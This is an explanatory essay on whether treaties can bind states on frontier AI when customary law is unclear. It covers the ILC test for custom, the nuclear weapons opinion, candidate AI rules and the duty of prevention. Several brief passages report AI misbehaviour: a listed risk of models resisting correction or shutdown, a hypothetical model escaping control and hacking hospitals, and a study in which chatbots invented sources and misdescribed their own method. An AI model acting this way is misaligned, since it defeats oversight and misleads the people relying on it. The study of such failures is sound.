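# Can treaties bind states on AI when customary international law is unclear?

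## Treaties, custom and frontier AI: what the question asks

International law is the body of rules that govern how states deal with one another. States make most of it themselves, through treaties and through customary international law, or custom, which is unwritten. A practice becomes custom when states follow it widely enough, and with enough agreement that the law requires or allows it.

Frontier AI is a new subject for international law. The term covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, nearly all of them built by private companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the risks of such models, including offensive hacking, help with developing chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. Such harm crosses borders, so a treaty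 is the obvious instrument for dealing with it. But lawyers disagree about what customary international law already requires of the states where companies build these models, and a few doubt custom altogether. Whether a treaty could create real obligations under those conditions depends a good deal on what "unclear" and "bind" mean.

### Where international law comes from

Lawyers usually treat Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, as a general list of the sources of international law. Strictly speaking, it is only an instruction to the judges about which law to apply, and it was written in 1920 for the Court's predecessor (International Court of Justice, 2019). According to Crawford's *Sources of International Law*, a proposed rule may count as international law if one or more of the recognised sources supports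 it.

Treaties come first on the Statute's list. A treaty is an agreement between states that they intend international law to govern, whatever its title. A letter posted in Portugal reaches Seoul because Portugal and South Korea both belong to the Universal Postal Union, whose treaties oblige each member to deliver the others' mail. The Statute's wording is "expressly recognized by the contesting states", so a treaty ordinarily binds only the states that joined it.

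Article 38 next lists custom, which it describes as "a general practice accepted as law". States must actually behave as the supposed rule describes, and they must accept that the law requires or permits the behaviour. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*. For example, the courts of one country do not put the serving president of another on trial, and states regard granting this immunity as a legal duty, so it is customary law. Hosts greet visiting presidents with red carpets and honour guards about as regularly, but no government thinks the law requires this, so it is only a courtesy.

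Article 38 then lists "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations", a dated phrase for principles that are found in legal systems everywhere and that an international court may borrow. One is that once a case has been finally decided, the losing party cannot bring it again. The list ends with judicial decisions and the writings of scholars, which help a court find the rules but do not rank equally with the other sources.

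Much of what governments promise each other falls outside Article 38. In 2014 the members of NATO pledged to aim at spending two per cent of national income on defence within a decade. Several missed the target and their allies complained, but nobody accused them of breaking international law, because the pledge was a political commitment. This is a promise that its makers do not intend to be legally binding. It can look like a treaty, since heads of government may sign it in front of cameras and it may run to many pages.

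### Whom a treaty would have to bind

A treaty on frontier AI would have to bind the United States and China above all. Schwab and colleagues find that developers in these two countries build most of the leading models. Their study maps the rules of twenty other jurisdictions, each of which has to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". France and Canada are the closest to exceptions, since Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but by the study's estimates of computing power both companies fall short of the frontier. The twenty jurisdictions have not filled the gap with domestic law either. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the sample are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the European Union legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. A treaty among these states could still be useful, for example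 by setting up shared testing or reporting, but it would not bind the countries where most frontier development takes place.

AI companies would not be parties to the treaty. International law applies mainly to states, and under Article 34 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), only states may be parties to cases before the court. So a treaty normally imposes duties on a company through the state that has jurisdiction over it.

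Suppose the United States and China agreed that no developer may release a model above some level of capability until outside testers have examined it. The United States, not OpenAI, would owe China this duty. To fulfill it, the United States would need a law or regulation requiring the tests and an agency able to check them. If OpenAI then released an untested model, it would answer to American regulators under American law. The United States might also have to answer to China, depending on the treaty's wording. A promise that no such release will happen is stricter than a promise to take reasonable steps to prevent one. Under either wording, the treaty depends on domestic law and enforcement, so it can fail even when both governments signed in good faith.

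The same focus on states limits what companies can contribute to custom. Most large developers publish their own safety policies, but even if these became uniform, they would not amount to the practice that custom requires. The *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, count only the practice of states and sometimes that of international organisations. The conduct of others is relevant only when assessing that practice.

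As of December 2026, no treaty limits the development of frontier AI, although the Council of Europe opened a general convention on AI for signature in 2024 and China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported a further agreement in July. In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended the same week with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but no commitment to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

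### Three ways in which custom can be unclear

People who call custom unclear may have quite different complaints in mind.

The mildest is *doubt about content*, where nobody can say with confidence what custom requires of a state on whose territory a company trains a frontier model. There may be no rule on the matter, or there may be a rule whose application is unsettled. The International Law Commission notes that lawyers sometimes accept a rule and still dispute its precise content. For instance, states broadly accept that each must take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to others, but it is unclear what such care requires when the activity is training an AI model. *Distinguishing the Legal Bindingness and Normative Content of Customary International Law*, a short essay from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), separates the question of whether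 a customary rule binds from the question of what it requires. Lawyers routinely make this distinction for treaties but less often for custom.

*Doubt about method* goes deeper, because it concerns how anyone finds out what custom is. The International Law Commission put the topic on its programme in 2012, received five reports from Michael Wood, the member in charge, and adopted sixteen conclusions in 2018. The General Assembly took note of them that December. The conclusions restate the test of practice plus acceptance as law and give guidance on weighing the evidence for each. The Commission acknowledges in its commentary that the process is "not always susceptible to exact formulations". A speaker who praised the project in the Commission's own debate called custom one of the "most elusive sources of international law". Haggenmacher (2021), in *An archaeological look at ‘international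 custom as evidence of a general practice’*, finds it paradoxical that lawyers everywhere treat the formula in Article 38 as the authentic definition of custom while constantly attacking its wording.

According to the Commission, states and courts have never adopted the rival theories that drop one of the two requirements, so the basic test is fairly secure. The disagreements are about how to apply it. For example, a diplomat's speech at the UN might count as something the state did, as evidence of what the state believes the law to be, or as both. Two competent lawyers could therefore reasonably reach different conclusions from the same government statements on AI.

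Another kind of doubt is *doubt about the source*, the suspicion that custom is not really law. Goldsmith and Posner (1999) gave it its best-known modern form in *A Theory of Customary International Law*. They used simple game theory to explain why states behave in the regular ways that lawyers describe as custom, and concluded that a sense of legal obligation (*opinio juris*) plays no part. On their account, states leave each other's ambassadors alone because each has ambassadors of its own to protect. If they are right, "custom" is a name for patterns of behavior that last only as long as the interests behind them.

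Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, a review of a later book by Goldsmith and Posner, accepts their assumption that states are rational but denies that their pessimism follows from it. He argues that international law can constrain rational states in important ways. The sceptical argument also has a gap that has little to do with game theory. Goldsmith and Posner explain why states comply, but a motive for complying with a rule does not determine whether the rule is law. Traffic law is still law even if a person stops at red lights purely from fear of a collision. A state could likewise accept a rule as law and keep it for selfish reasons. The sceptic can reply that traffic law has a legislature behind it while custom has only the states' attitudes, so if these attitudes do not affect what states do, there is nothing left for the law to consist in. That reply is fair, and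 it makes doubts about custom as a source of law harder to dismiss than they first appear.

These complaints have very different implications for a treaty. Doubt about the content of custom is, if anything, a reason to negotiate one, since states can write down what custom leaves vague. Doubt about method would matter mainly where the parties had to rely on custom, for example to settle a point the text leaves open. Doubt about custom as a source of law is harder to deal with, because it is not specific to AI and has no obvious limit.

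### Binding and enforceable

"Bind" also needs defining. A duty is binding if it exists in law, so a state that fails to perform it commits a legal wrong. It is enforceable if some procedure or pressure can be used to make the state perform it. A duty can be binding without being enforceable. For example, a borrower who moves beyond the reach of every court still owes the money. The two are easy to confuse because they mostly go together within a well-run country.

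Treaties commonly bind states without giving any court the power to rule on a breach. Under Article 36 of its Statute, the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states concerned consent. They may refer a dispute to the Court together, they may have accepted its jurisdiction in a treaty, or they may have declared in advance that they accept it for legal disputes with any state that has done the same. Neither the United States nor China has such a declaration in force. If they concluded an AI treaty without a clause on disputes, a breach might never come before a judge, but it would still violate the treaty. States can also face pressure to keep promises that have no legal force. For example, a government may fully honour a political commitment because a trading partner has threatened tariffs.

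Some of the pessimism about AI treaties depends on this ambiguity. Schwab and colleagues report an argument by the analyst Anton Leicht that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic imperative. This is too strong as a claim about law, since the United States is a party to many treaties and could join another. But it may well be right as a prediction about what Washington would sign, or would keep complying with once compliance became burdensome. In that case the obstacle is political, and clarifying customary law would do little to remove it.

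### The puzzle

There remains a worry about binding in the strict sense. It needs only a few steps:

1. A treaty binds its parties because a more basic rule of international law requires states to keep the agreements they have made. The rule goes by a Latin name, *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept".
2. No treaty can be the ultimate source of this rule, because a treaty that laid it down would need the rule already in order to bind anyone.
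3. The rule must therefore come from somewhere else, and the usual answer is custom.
4. Custom is unclear.
5. So it is unclear whether treaties bind, and a treaty on frontier AI is no exception.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties shows why the second step is hard to avoid. This 1969 treaty governs how states make, read and end treaties, and its Article 26 states *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that states must keep their treaties. But the Convention is itself a treaty, and the United States signed it without ratifying it, so the Convention alone cannot be what obliges the United States to keep its agreements.

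Article 38 of the ICJ Statute does not solve this problem either, because the Statute is also a treaty. Mejía-Lemos, in *Custom and the Regulation of ‘the Sources of International Law’*, quotes the view that Article 38 "cannot itself be creative of the legal validity of the sources" it lists, and gets its authority from reflecting what states do. He also quotes a statement that lawyers regard the article as customary law in its own right. If so, even the list that names treaties as a source depends on custom.

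The conclusion would also apply to treaties on the post and air travel and to every peace settlement now in force, so most people will suspect that the argument contains a mistake, though it is harder to say where. The argument works only if the doubt in the fourth step is about the same rule as the first step. Uncertainty over what custom requires of a state with AI laboratories does not obviously extend to that rule. Scepticism about custom as such would extend to it, if that scepticism were sound. The third step can also be challenged, since some writers base the duty to keep agreements on consent itself, or on a principle more basic than either treaty or custom.

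## How a customary rule is identified, and why none is settled for frontier AI

Lawyers have a fairly settled procedure for determining whether a customary rule exists, and anyone can apply it to frontier AI. The most authoritative version is in the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, which are guidance, not a treaty, and the Commission lists no treaty that grew out of them. The UN General Assembly brings the conclusions to the attention of states and anyone else who has to identify custom, in a resolution printed in its *Report of the International Law Commission* (2018).

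### The Commission's test

The test for a customary rule has two parts, general practice and *opinio juris* (legal conviction), and the International Law Commission calls for separate evidence of each. Legal conviction without supporting practice is "mere aspiration".

Practice covers nearly everything a state does through its government, legislature or courts, including statements such as diplomatic protests and official guidance to private companies. Inaction counts only if it is deliberate. Other states must also know about the conduct, which rules out secret policies. If the organs of one state contradict each other, its practice has to be assessed as a whole. For example, Greece's supreme court once denied a foreign state immunity for its army's wartime conduct, but the Greek government refused to enforce the judgment and a special court took the opposite view. The ICJ therefore treated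 Greek practice as evidence in favour of immunity.

The practice must also be general, meaning widespread, representative and consistent. The Commission sets no minimum number of states, but it asks for near-uniformity. The ICJ once rejected a supposed ten-mile limit at sea because some states used it and others used different limits. Violations do not defeat a rule as long as states treat them as violations, so a government that falsely denies torturing prisoners still supports the ban on torture.

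The practice of "specially affected" states matters most. For a rule about shipping, these are the coastal states and the states whose flags the ships fly. For frontier AI, they would certainly include the United States and China, because most leading developers work there, not because the two countries are powerful. Arguably, they also include countries that the models could harm. A customary rule can form without any minimum period of practice, so the newness of frontier AI does not in itself prevent one, although the Commission rejects "instant custom".

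*Opinio juris* is harder to prove, since governments seldom explain their motives. The clearest evidence is a public statement that international law requires or permits something. A national law is most useful as evidence if lawmakers said they were carrying out a customary duty. Conduct that goes against a state's interests is better evidence than conduct that serves them. Complying with a treaty does not by itself show *opinio juris*, since the state may only be doing what it promised. Silence can show acceptance, but only if the state knew of the practice, had time to respond and had some reason to, usually because the practice affected its interests.

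A UN resolution can be evidence of what states accept as law, but it cannot create custom on its own, however large the majority. The strength of that evidence depends on the resolution's wording, how many states voted against it or abstained, and the reasons governments gave for their votes.

Custom normally binds every state, including states that had no part in forming it. The exception is a *persistent objector*, a state that objects while a rule is still forming and keeps objecting. According to the International Law Commission, the state must object clearly, make its objection known to other governments, and repeat it whenever silence would suggest that it had given in. A state that first objects after the rule has formed is still bound. The exemption presupposes that a rule has formed for everyone else. If many states object, no rule forms, and with frontier AI the objections of the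 United States and China alone might be enough to prevent one.

A smaller group of states can also develop a custom that applies only among themselves. In principle, the nuclear powers or even just two states could do this. One member of the International Law Commission worried during its debates that such "particular" custom could blur the line between custom and treaties.

### Fifty years without nuclear war, and no customary ban

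In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The court replied in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion, which is legal advice to a UN body and not a judgment between states.

The case for a customary ban on using nuclear weapons seemed strong. No state had used one since 1945, and since 1961 the General Assembly had adopted repeated resolutions declaring their use illegal. States that defended the weapons answered that they had always reserved the right to use them in self-defence, and that they had not used them because the circumstances that might justify it had never arisen.

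The International Court of Justice (1996) could not find *opinio juris* because states were "profoundly divided" over what fifty years of not using nuclear weapons meant. The non-use counted as practice, but it could have resulted from either a sense of legal duty or good fortune, and the nuclear powers had always insisted that it did not reflect any such duty.

The resolutions did not establish a customary ban, partly because many states had voted against several of them or abstained. The Court also noted that in the 1961 resolution the Assembly had applied general rules on warfare to conclude that using nuclear weapons was illegal. If a specific ban had existed, the Assembly could simply have cited it. The Assembly also asked states every year to conclude a treaty banning the weapons, which to the Court showed that a great many of them wanted a ban. The Court accepted that an *opinio juris*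 was beginning to form, but found that the continuing practice of deterrence hindered it.

The Court found, by eleven votes to three, that neither custom nor treaties comprehensively ban nuclear weapons. It found unanimously that no rule specifically authorises their use and that any use must comply with the law of armed conflict.

The judges divided seven to seven on the most famous finding, which passed on President Bedjaoui's casting vote. The Court advised that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. An early appraisal, *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases*, pointed out that only seven of the fourteen judges had approved this advice.

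The seven judges who voted against the finding on self-defence disagreed about the most basic question in the case, which was whether a comprehensive ban on the weapons exists. Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma had also voted against the finding that there is no such ban, while the other four had accepted it. The tie was therefore not a split between seven judges for the weapons and seven against.

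Shi, a member of the majority, had reservations in *Declaration of Judge Shi* about the role the Court gave to deterrence in working out the existing law. He thought that deterrence was a policy of certain states and that the law should regulate it, rather than the reverse. His view is attractive but hard to reconcile with the Commission's test. That test requires a practice to be nearly uniform and accepted by states as law, so the open dissent of the states that own the weapons must carry some weight.

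### Testing a frontier model before release

No international court has applied the test for customary law to frontier AI. A duty to test models before release is one of the more plausible candidates for a customary rule, because governments have endorsed testing many times since 2023.

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that developers of frontier AI have a particular responsibility for its safety, including through testing. That year the G7 countries also asked developers to evaluate advanced systems before and after release, in the voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review, cites the code alongside the Council of Europe's convention. Since August 2025 European Union law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate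 them. Since 2023 China has required a security assessment before a company launches a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. British and American government institutes have tested models before release, by agreement with the companies.

Much of the evidence counts against a customary rule restraining frontier AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. At the Paris summit the next month, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit statement. That September, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. China signed the Paris statement, but its policy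 supports a slowdown no more than American policy does. A Chinese government plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. California passed a safety law for large developers in 2025. Under the International Law Commission's guidance, however, a central government's practice usually carries more weight than that of a state within the country, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

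There is no customary duty to test frontier AI, because state practice is not uniform and there is even less evidence of *opinio juris*. Europe requires evaluation for large-scale risks, China's assessments deal largely with content, and federal testing in the United States has been mostly voluntary. Neither the European Union nor China presented its rules as required by customary law. A duty could develop if the American and Chinese governments came to require similar tests and said that the law obliged them to. The American statements are probably too general to make the United States a persistent objector to such a duty, and a government can refuse to slow down AI development and still test.

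### Keeping a human in control of major military decisions

A duty to keep humans in control of major military decisions comes closest to being custom, at least for nuclear weapons. *Large Language Models and International Law* (Deeks and Hollis, 2025) notes that the United States, Britain and France have all committed to keeping a human involved in nuclear command. In 2023 President Biden reportedly raised the matter with President Xi Jinping, but China would not make the commitment. In November 2024 the two leaders jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no such commitment, according to Deeks and Hollis.

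Four of the five recognised nuclear powers have therefore said much the same thing, but none of them said that the law required human control. The three Western governments adopted their position as policy, and Deeks and Hollis think that the Biden–Xi statement was also a political commitment. The practice is also hard to verify because states keep the workings of their nuclear command systems secret, and conduct that other states do not know about cannot contribute to custom.

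The wider version of the rule, for all weapons, is less settled. Campaigners first used the term *meaningful human control*, which became central to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, reports that many states have adopted it while others sharply disagree. American policy, for instance, uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. Kgomosotho adds that new vocabulary does not change the law without state practice and *opinio juris*.

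In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against. The resolution set up consultations but did not declare an existing rule. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China did not. The UN talks that November did not commit any state to binding limits either.

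The International Court of Justice's reasoning in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons applies here almost unchanged. States that keep asking to negotiate a rule probably do not think it already exists. A narrow custom could form among the nuclear powers within some years, but only if Russia joins and all five governments start describing human control as a duty.

### Warning other states of a serious AI incident

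If a model escaped its developer's control and started breaking into foreign hospitals' computer systems, most people would expect the government concerned to warn other governments. There is very little state practice to show that customary law requires this.

European Union law obliges developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a domestic regulator, and California's law contains a similar duty. The voluntary Hiroshima code encourages organisations that develop AI to share information about incidents, including with governments. None of these instruments obliges one government to tell another about an incident. The understanding that Trump announced after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 came without public details. A hotline between two governments is also weak evidence of such a duty, because governments open hotlines when they find them useful, whether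 or not they believe the law requires them.

Nuclear accidents are the obvious analogy. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states concluded a convention that requires early notification of such accidents. The convention could show that states accept a general duty to warn, but it could equally show that customary law contained no such duty. The International Law Commission cautions that states often write treaties precisely because no customary rule exists.

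A specific duty to report AI incidents is therefore the weakest of these candidates, though it is perhaps the least controversial as policy. A state might still have to give a warning in some cases under the older and broader duty of prevention. Precaution is a less certain basis for requiring one, because lawyers still dispute whether it is custom (*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

### Does the method find anything real?

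All these verdicts assume that the Commission's test picks out something that exists. Goldsmith and Posner, whose scepticism about custom rests on game theory, would say that it does not. On their theory, the regularities that lawyers call custom come from four situations:

- *Coincidence of interest*: each state does what it would do anyway. Two states leave each other's fishing boats alone because seizing them is not worth the fuel.
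- *Coercion*: a strong state makes a weak one comply.
- *Cooperation*: two states both gain over time by holding back, though each would gain more today by cheating.
- *Coordination*: states want to do the same thing and care less about which thing it is, as with a common radio frequency for ships in distress.

Cooperation is the interesting case, and incident warnings show how it works. Let two states each gain 3 a year if both warn each other, and 1 if both keep quiet. A state that keeps quiet while the other warns gains 4, and the one that warned gains 0. Each state values next year's gains at a fraction *d* of this year's. Warning every year is then worth 3/(1 − *d*). Keeping quiet once, after which neither state ever warns again, is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). So warning pays if

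3 ≥ 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, which gives *d* ≥ 1/3.

Two moderately patient states will warn each other, though duty plays no part in the calculation. Goldsmith and Posner therefore leave *opinio juris* out of their explanation, although an observer may well describe the warnings as a customary duty. Goldsmith and Posner also doubt that such cooperation extends far beyond pairs of states, because cheating becomes hard to detect and punish with more states involved.

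Guzman replies that rational states care about their reputations, because a state that breaks an acknowledged legal duty makes its other commitments less credible. Suppose a state that keeps quiet loses 0.5 in reputation when states regard warning as a legal duty, and nothing when they do not. The gain from cheating then falls from 4 to 3.5 where the duty is recognised, and states will warn each other at any *d* of at least 1/5. Some states that were too impatient to cooperate before will now do so. If the numbers are anything like these, *opinio juris* does affect behaviour, through the self-interest that Goldsmith and Posner assume.

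They could reasonably answer that states lose reputation by disappointing other states' expectations, and that a well-known policy creates expectations too. To settle the dispute, one would want cases in which states followed a rule against their own interests and gave the law as their reason. The International Law Commission treats practice that goes against a state's interests as better evidence of legal conviction for much the same reason. There are no clear cases on frontier AI. Governments have tested models and promised human control when it suited them, which both sides would expect at this stage. The conclusions about the three candidate rules therefore do not depend on which side is right about custom in general.

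Other critics accept that custom matters but doubt that anyone identifies it in the way the International Law Commission describes. Deeks and Hollis cite Monica Hakimi, who argues that in daily use custom "works nothing like a rulebook", and Harlan Cohen, who thinks it impractical, if not impossible, to survey the practice of some two hundred states. Judges may instead reason from broad principles and look at the practice afterwards, if at all. The Commission cautiously allows some deduction of this kind, though one member complained that even discussing it "watered down" the two-element test. The method matters for AI because a judge who reasons from a general duty not to harm other states might find several specific rules on frontier models, even though a survey of state practice would find none.

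### Asking a language model what custom is

AI could address Cohen's complaint about two hundred states by doing the reading. Deeks and Hollis, two American law professors, tried this with ChatGPT and Meta AI. They asked them about rules whose status they already knew or could check. Some were firmly established, like the ban on torture and the immunity of foreign states. Others were contested or plainly not law, such as a ban on the death penalty and a territorial sea of fifteen nautical miles. They also asked about the practice of particular countries and about persistent objectors, and then asked for sources. Questioning ChatGPT about custom took less than forty minutes and produced more than forty pages.

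Both systems gave good answers about the status of rules, including that custom bans torture but does not forbid the death penalty. When Deeks and Hollis suggested treating the countries that still execute people as persistent objectors, ChatGPT's response rejected the suggestion because widespread disagreement is different from a few states objecting to a rule that the rest accept. ChatGPT was also good at finding material on countries that lawyers tend to neglect, such as a 2017 Nigerian statute against torture.

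ChatGPT was asked how many states would have to abolish the death penalty before a ban became custom. Its answer emphasised that no fixed number applies, but then suggested 75 to 80 per cent. Meta AI gave two estimates, 100 to 120 states and 50 to 70. These figures have no basis in the Commission's test.

The sources were much worse. ChatGPT's only source for its account of how Global South countries view a rule on state responsibility was a report on violence against gay and transgender people in Africa, which contained no evidence of those countries' views on the rule. ChatGPT also said Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a 200-mile territorial sea, but withdrew the statement when the professors pressed it. Meta AI invented an ICJ opinion on the death penalty.

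Deeks and Hollis also asked ChatGPT about its method. It replied that it looked for state practice and *opinio juris*, as the textbooks recommend. In a separate conversation, it said that it predicts likely words from patterns in its training data and does not weigh evidence of practice. Deeks and Hollis recommend treating such a system like a student researcher whose work needs checking.

In this informal trial, two experts judged the answers without a scoring scheme, and the ChatGPT version they used had training data only up to July 2024, so its error rate is weak evidence about current systems. Better models would not automatically solve the problems with training data. Deeks and Hollis could not tell how much of it was real state practice and how much was commentary by scholars and campaigners, and they fear that governments will publish material to shift the answers. None of the customary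 rules they tested was about AI, but these problems should be worst for AI because there is so little state practice and so much writing about what the rules ought to be.

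## General duties that may already apply to states where AI is built

A state can owe duties on AI under a general rule that doesn't mention AI, just as a ban on poisoning a neighbour's river covers chemicals invented after the ban. So although states have not formed a specific customary rule on frontier AI, the United States and China may already have to supervise the companies that build it. Lawyers derive such a duty from the customary law on cross-border harm, the human right to life, and the law on hacking launched from a state's territory.

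### The duty of prevention

The duty of prevention requires a state to take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to other states. Its history starts with a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the matter to arbitration, and in 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Canada had to pay compensation, and the tribunal set limits on how the smelter could operate.

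The Trail Smelter award is an attractive parallel for AI because a company did the damage and a government was held responsible, but it is weaker legal authority than its fame suggests. Canada had agreed by treaty to pay for the earlier damage before the tribunal sat. The tribunal also found no international decision on air pollution, and took much of its reasoning from US Supreme Court cases between American states.

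In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in *Corfu Channel* (1949) the ICJ held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The Court said that every state has a duty not to knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. It inferred Albania's knowledge from evidence that Albania kept a close watch on the channel and that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines so near the shore, not merely from Albania's control of the coast.

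*Trail Smelter* is about serious harm, while *Corfu Channel* is about what a government knew and whether another state's rights were at stake. An AI incident could easily meet one of these tests and fail the other. The ICJ has since combined the two tests for environmental harm. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), it treated prevention as a customary rule, traced it to *Corfu Channel*, and held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment.

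Argentina had brought that case because Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on the river between them. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its treaty duties to inform and consult, but that Argentina had not proved the pollution it alleged. The Court also held that a state must assess an industrial project's environmental impact in advance if the project may cause significant harm across a border. So a state can break its procedural duties even if no harm crosses the border. If the same law covered frontier AI, a government that let a company train a dangerous model without any assessment might be in breach before the model caused any harm.

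### What the climate opinion of 2025 says about care

The ICJ gave its fullest account of the duty of prevention on 23 July 2025, in an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Its fifteen judges were unanimous. The opinion does not bind states, but Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on States' legal obligations* calls it an authoritative interpretation of the law.

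Prevention is a duty of *due diligence*: a state must make a reasonable effort but need not succeed. The Court said that what counts as reasonable depends on the state's circumstances, but that the character of a risk can also call for a general standard. It held that the standard for climate change is "stringent" because science has "indisputably established" the risk and because all states both contribute to it and suffer from it. It added, repeating a passage from *Pulp Mills*, that a state must adopt rules and enforce them with some vigilance.

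The duty covers private conduct. According to Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025), a state that regulates private actors inadequately may breach its obligations. The breach is the government's failure to regulate, and a coal company's emissions do not themselves become acts of the state.

The due diligence standard also applies to commitments that states choose for themselves. Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own climate plan. *ICJ Advisory Opinion* explains that the Court held a country's discretion over this plan to be limited, because it must exercise due diligence so that the plans together can keep warming to 1.5 degrees. A government under a similar duty on AI could hardly meet it by letting each developer choose its own safeguards and never checking whether they were adequate.

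The Court also allowed non-binding international standards to count as evidence of what care requires, which gives some legal weight to documents that could not create a duty themselves. For example, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is a political commitment, but if a state already has a duty to prevent harm from AI, a judge could cite the declaration's passage on safety testing as evidence of what careful governments do.

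The opinion also matters for any future treaty because it addresses whether treaties displace customary law. Some high-emitting countries argued that the climate treaties took precedence in defining what states must do, under the principle that a specific rule prevails over a general one on the same subject (*lex specialis*). According to IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), the Court rejected this argument, finding neither an actual conflict between the treaties and custom nor any sign that the parties had meant to exclude custom. States therefore owe duties under both. A state that fully performs the climate treaties in good faith probably meets its customary duty too, though not automatically. A state outside the treaties still has the customary duty, and it must show that its own policies are good enough unless it cooperates with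 the treaty members to an equivalent degree.

Suppose the United States and China agreed only to test whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons. Under the Court's reasoning, this treaty would not change whatever customary law requires of them on hacking. They could agree to set the customary duty aside between themselves, but they would have to make this clear, and they could not give up the rights of third countries. On climate, at least, states owe the duty to the international community as a whole, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*.

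How much of this applies to AI is a separate question. The General Assembly had asked about greenhouse gases, and the Court confined its answer to the climate and the environment. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only activities that do harm through their physical consequences. That would include harm from an engineered virus that spreads from a laboratory, and perhaps from a chemical leak that an AI agent caused by tampering with a factory's controls, but not from the theft of files.

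Supporters of a wider duty can reply that the duty of prevention grew out of *Corfu Channel*, which did not concern the environment. This is a good reply, and it makes it hard to believe that a state may ignore a known danger to its neighbours merely because the danger comes from software. But it does not show that the "stringent" standard applies to AI. The Court based that standard on a scientific consensus about climate change, and there is no comparable consensus about the worst risks of AI. For those risks, one could claim at most the ordinary standard, which requires what is reasonable given the risk.

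### Precaution and the right to life

The lack of consensus need not be an obstacle if international law requires states to act before the science is settled. Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that it does, based on the *precautionary principle*. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

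Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, and nobody can rule it out.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so a state may not cite this disagreement as a reason for doing nothing.
3. The principle applies to dangerous technologies generally, and not only to the environment.
4. The right to life obliges a state to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats that private companies create and that reach people abroad.
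5. Read together with precaution, the right to life also covers grave threats of unknown likelihood.
6. States must therefore regulate the development of AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The first premise is modest, and the fourth has respectable support. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, says that states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and that they can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to license and supervise dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has accepted that a state can be responsible when its activities cause environmental damage that harms people in other countries.

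The fourth premise is weaker when the harm crosses a border. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights declined to hear a complaint by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries over greenhouse gases, because the young people were not within those countries' jurisdiction. So two regional courts disagree about the kind of claim an Australian would have to bring against the United States. Threats that are years away are also hard to litigate. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point to a case in which the Human Rights Committee considered how rising seas might threaten islanders in the Torres Strait in ten to fifteen years. But the Committee did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them.

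The second premise is the weakest, and much of the argument depends on it. Calling precaution a "general principle" can mean that it appears in legal systems everywhere, the sense used in Article 38, or that international law has developed it independently. Druzin and his colleagues mainly argue the latter, citing environmental treaties, rulings and textbooks. These show that precaution is widely accepted in environmental law, but not that it has the same force elsewhere or can bind a state without support from another rule.

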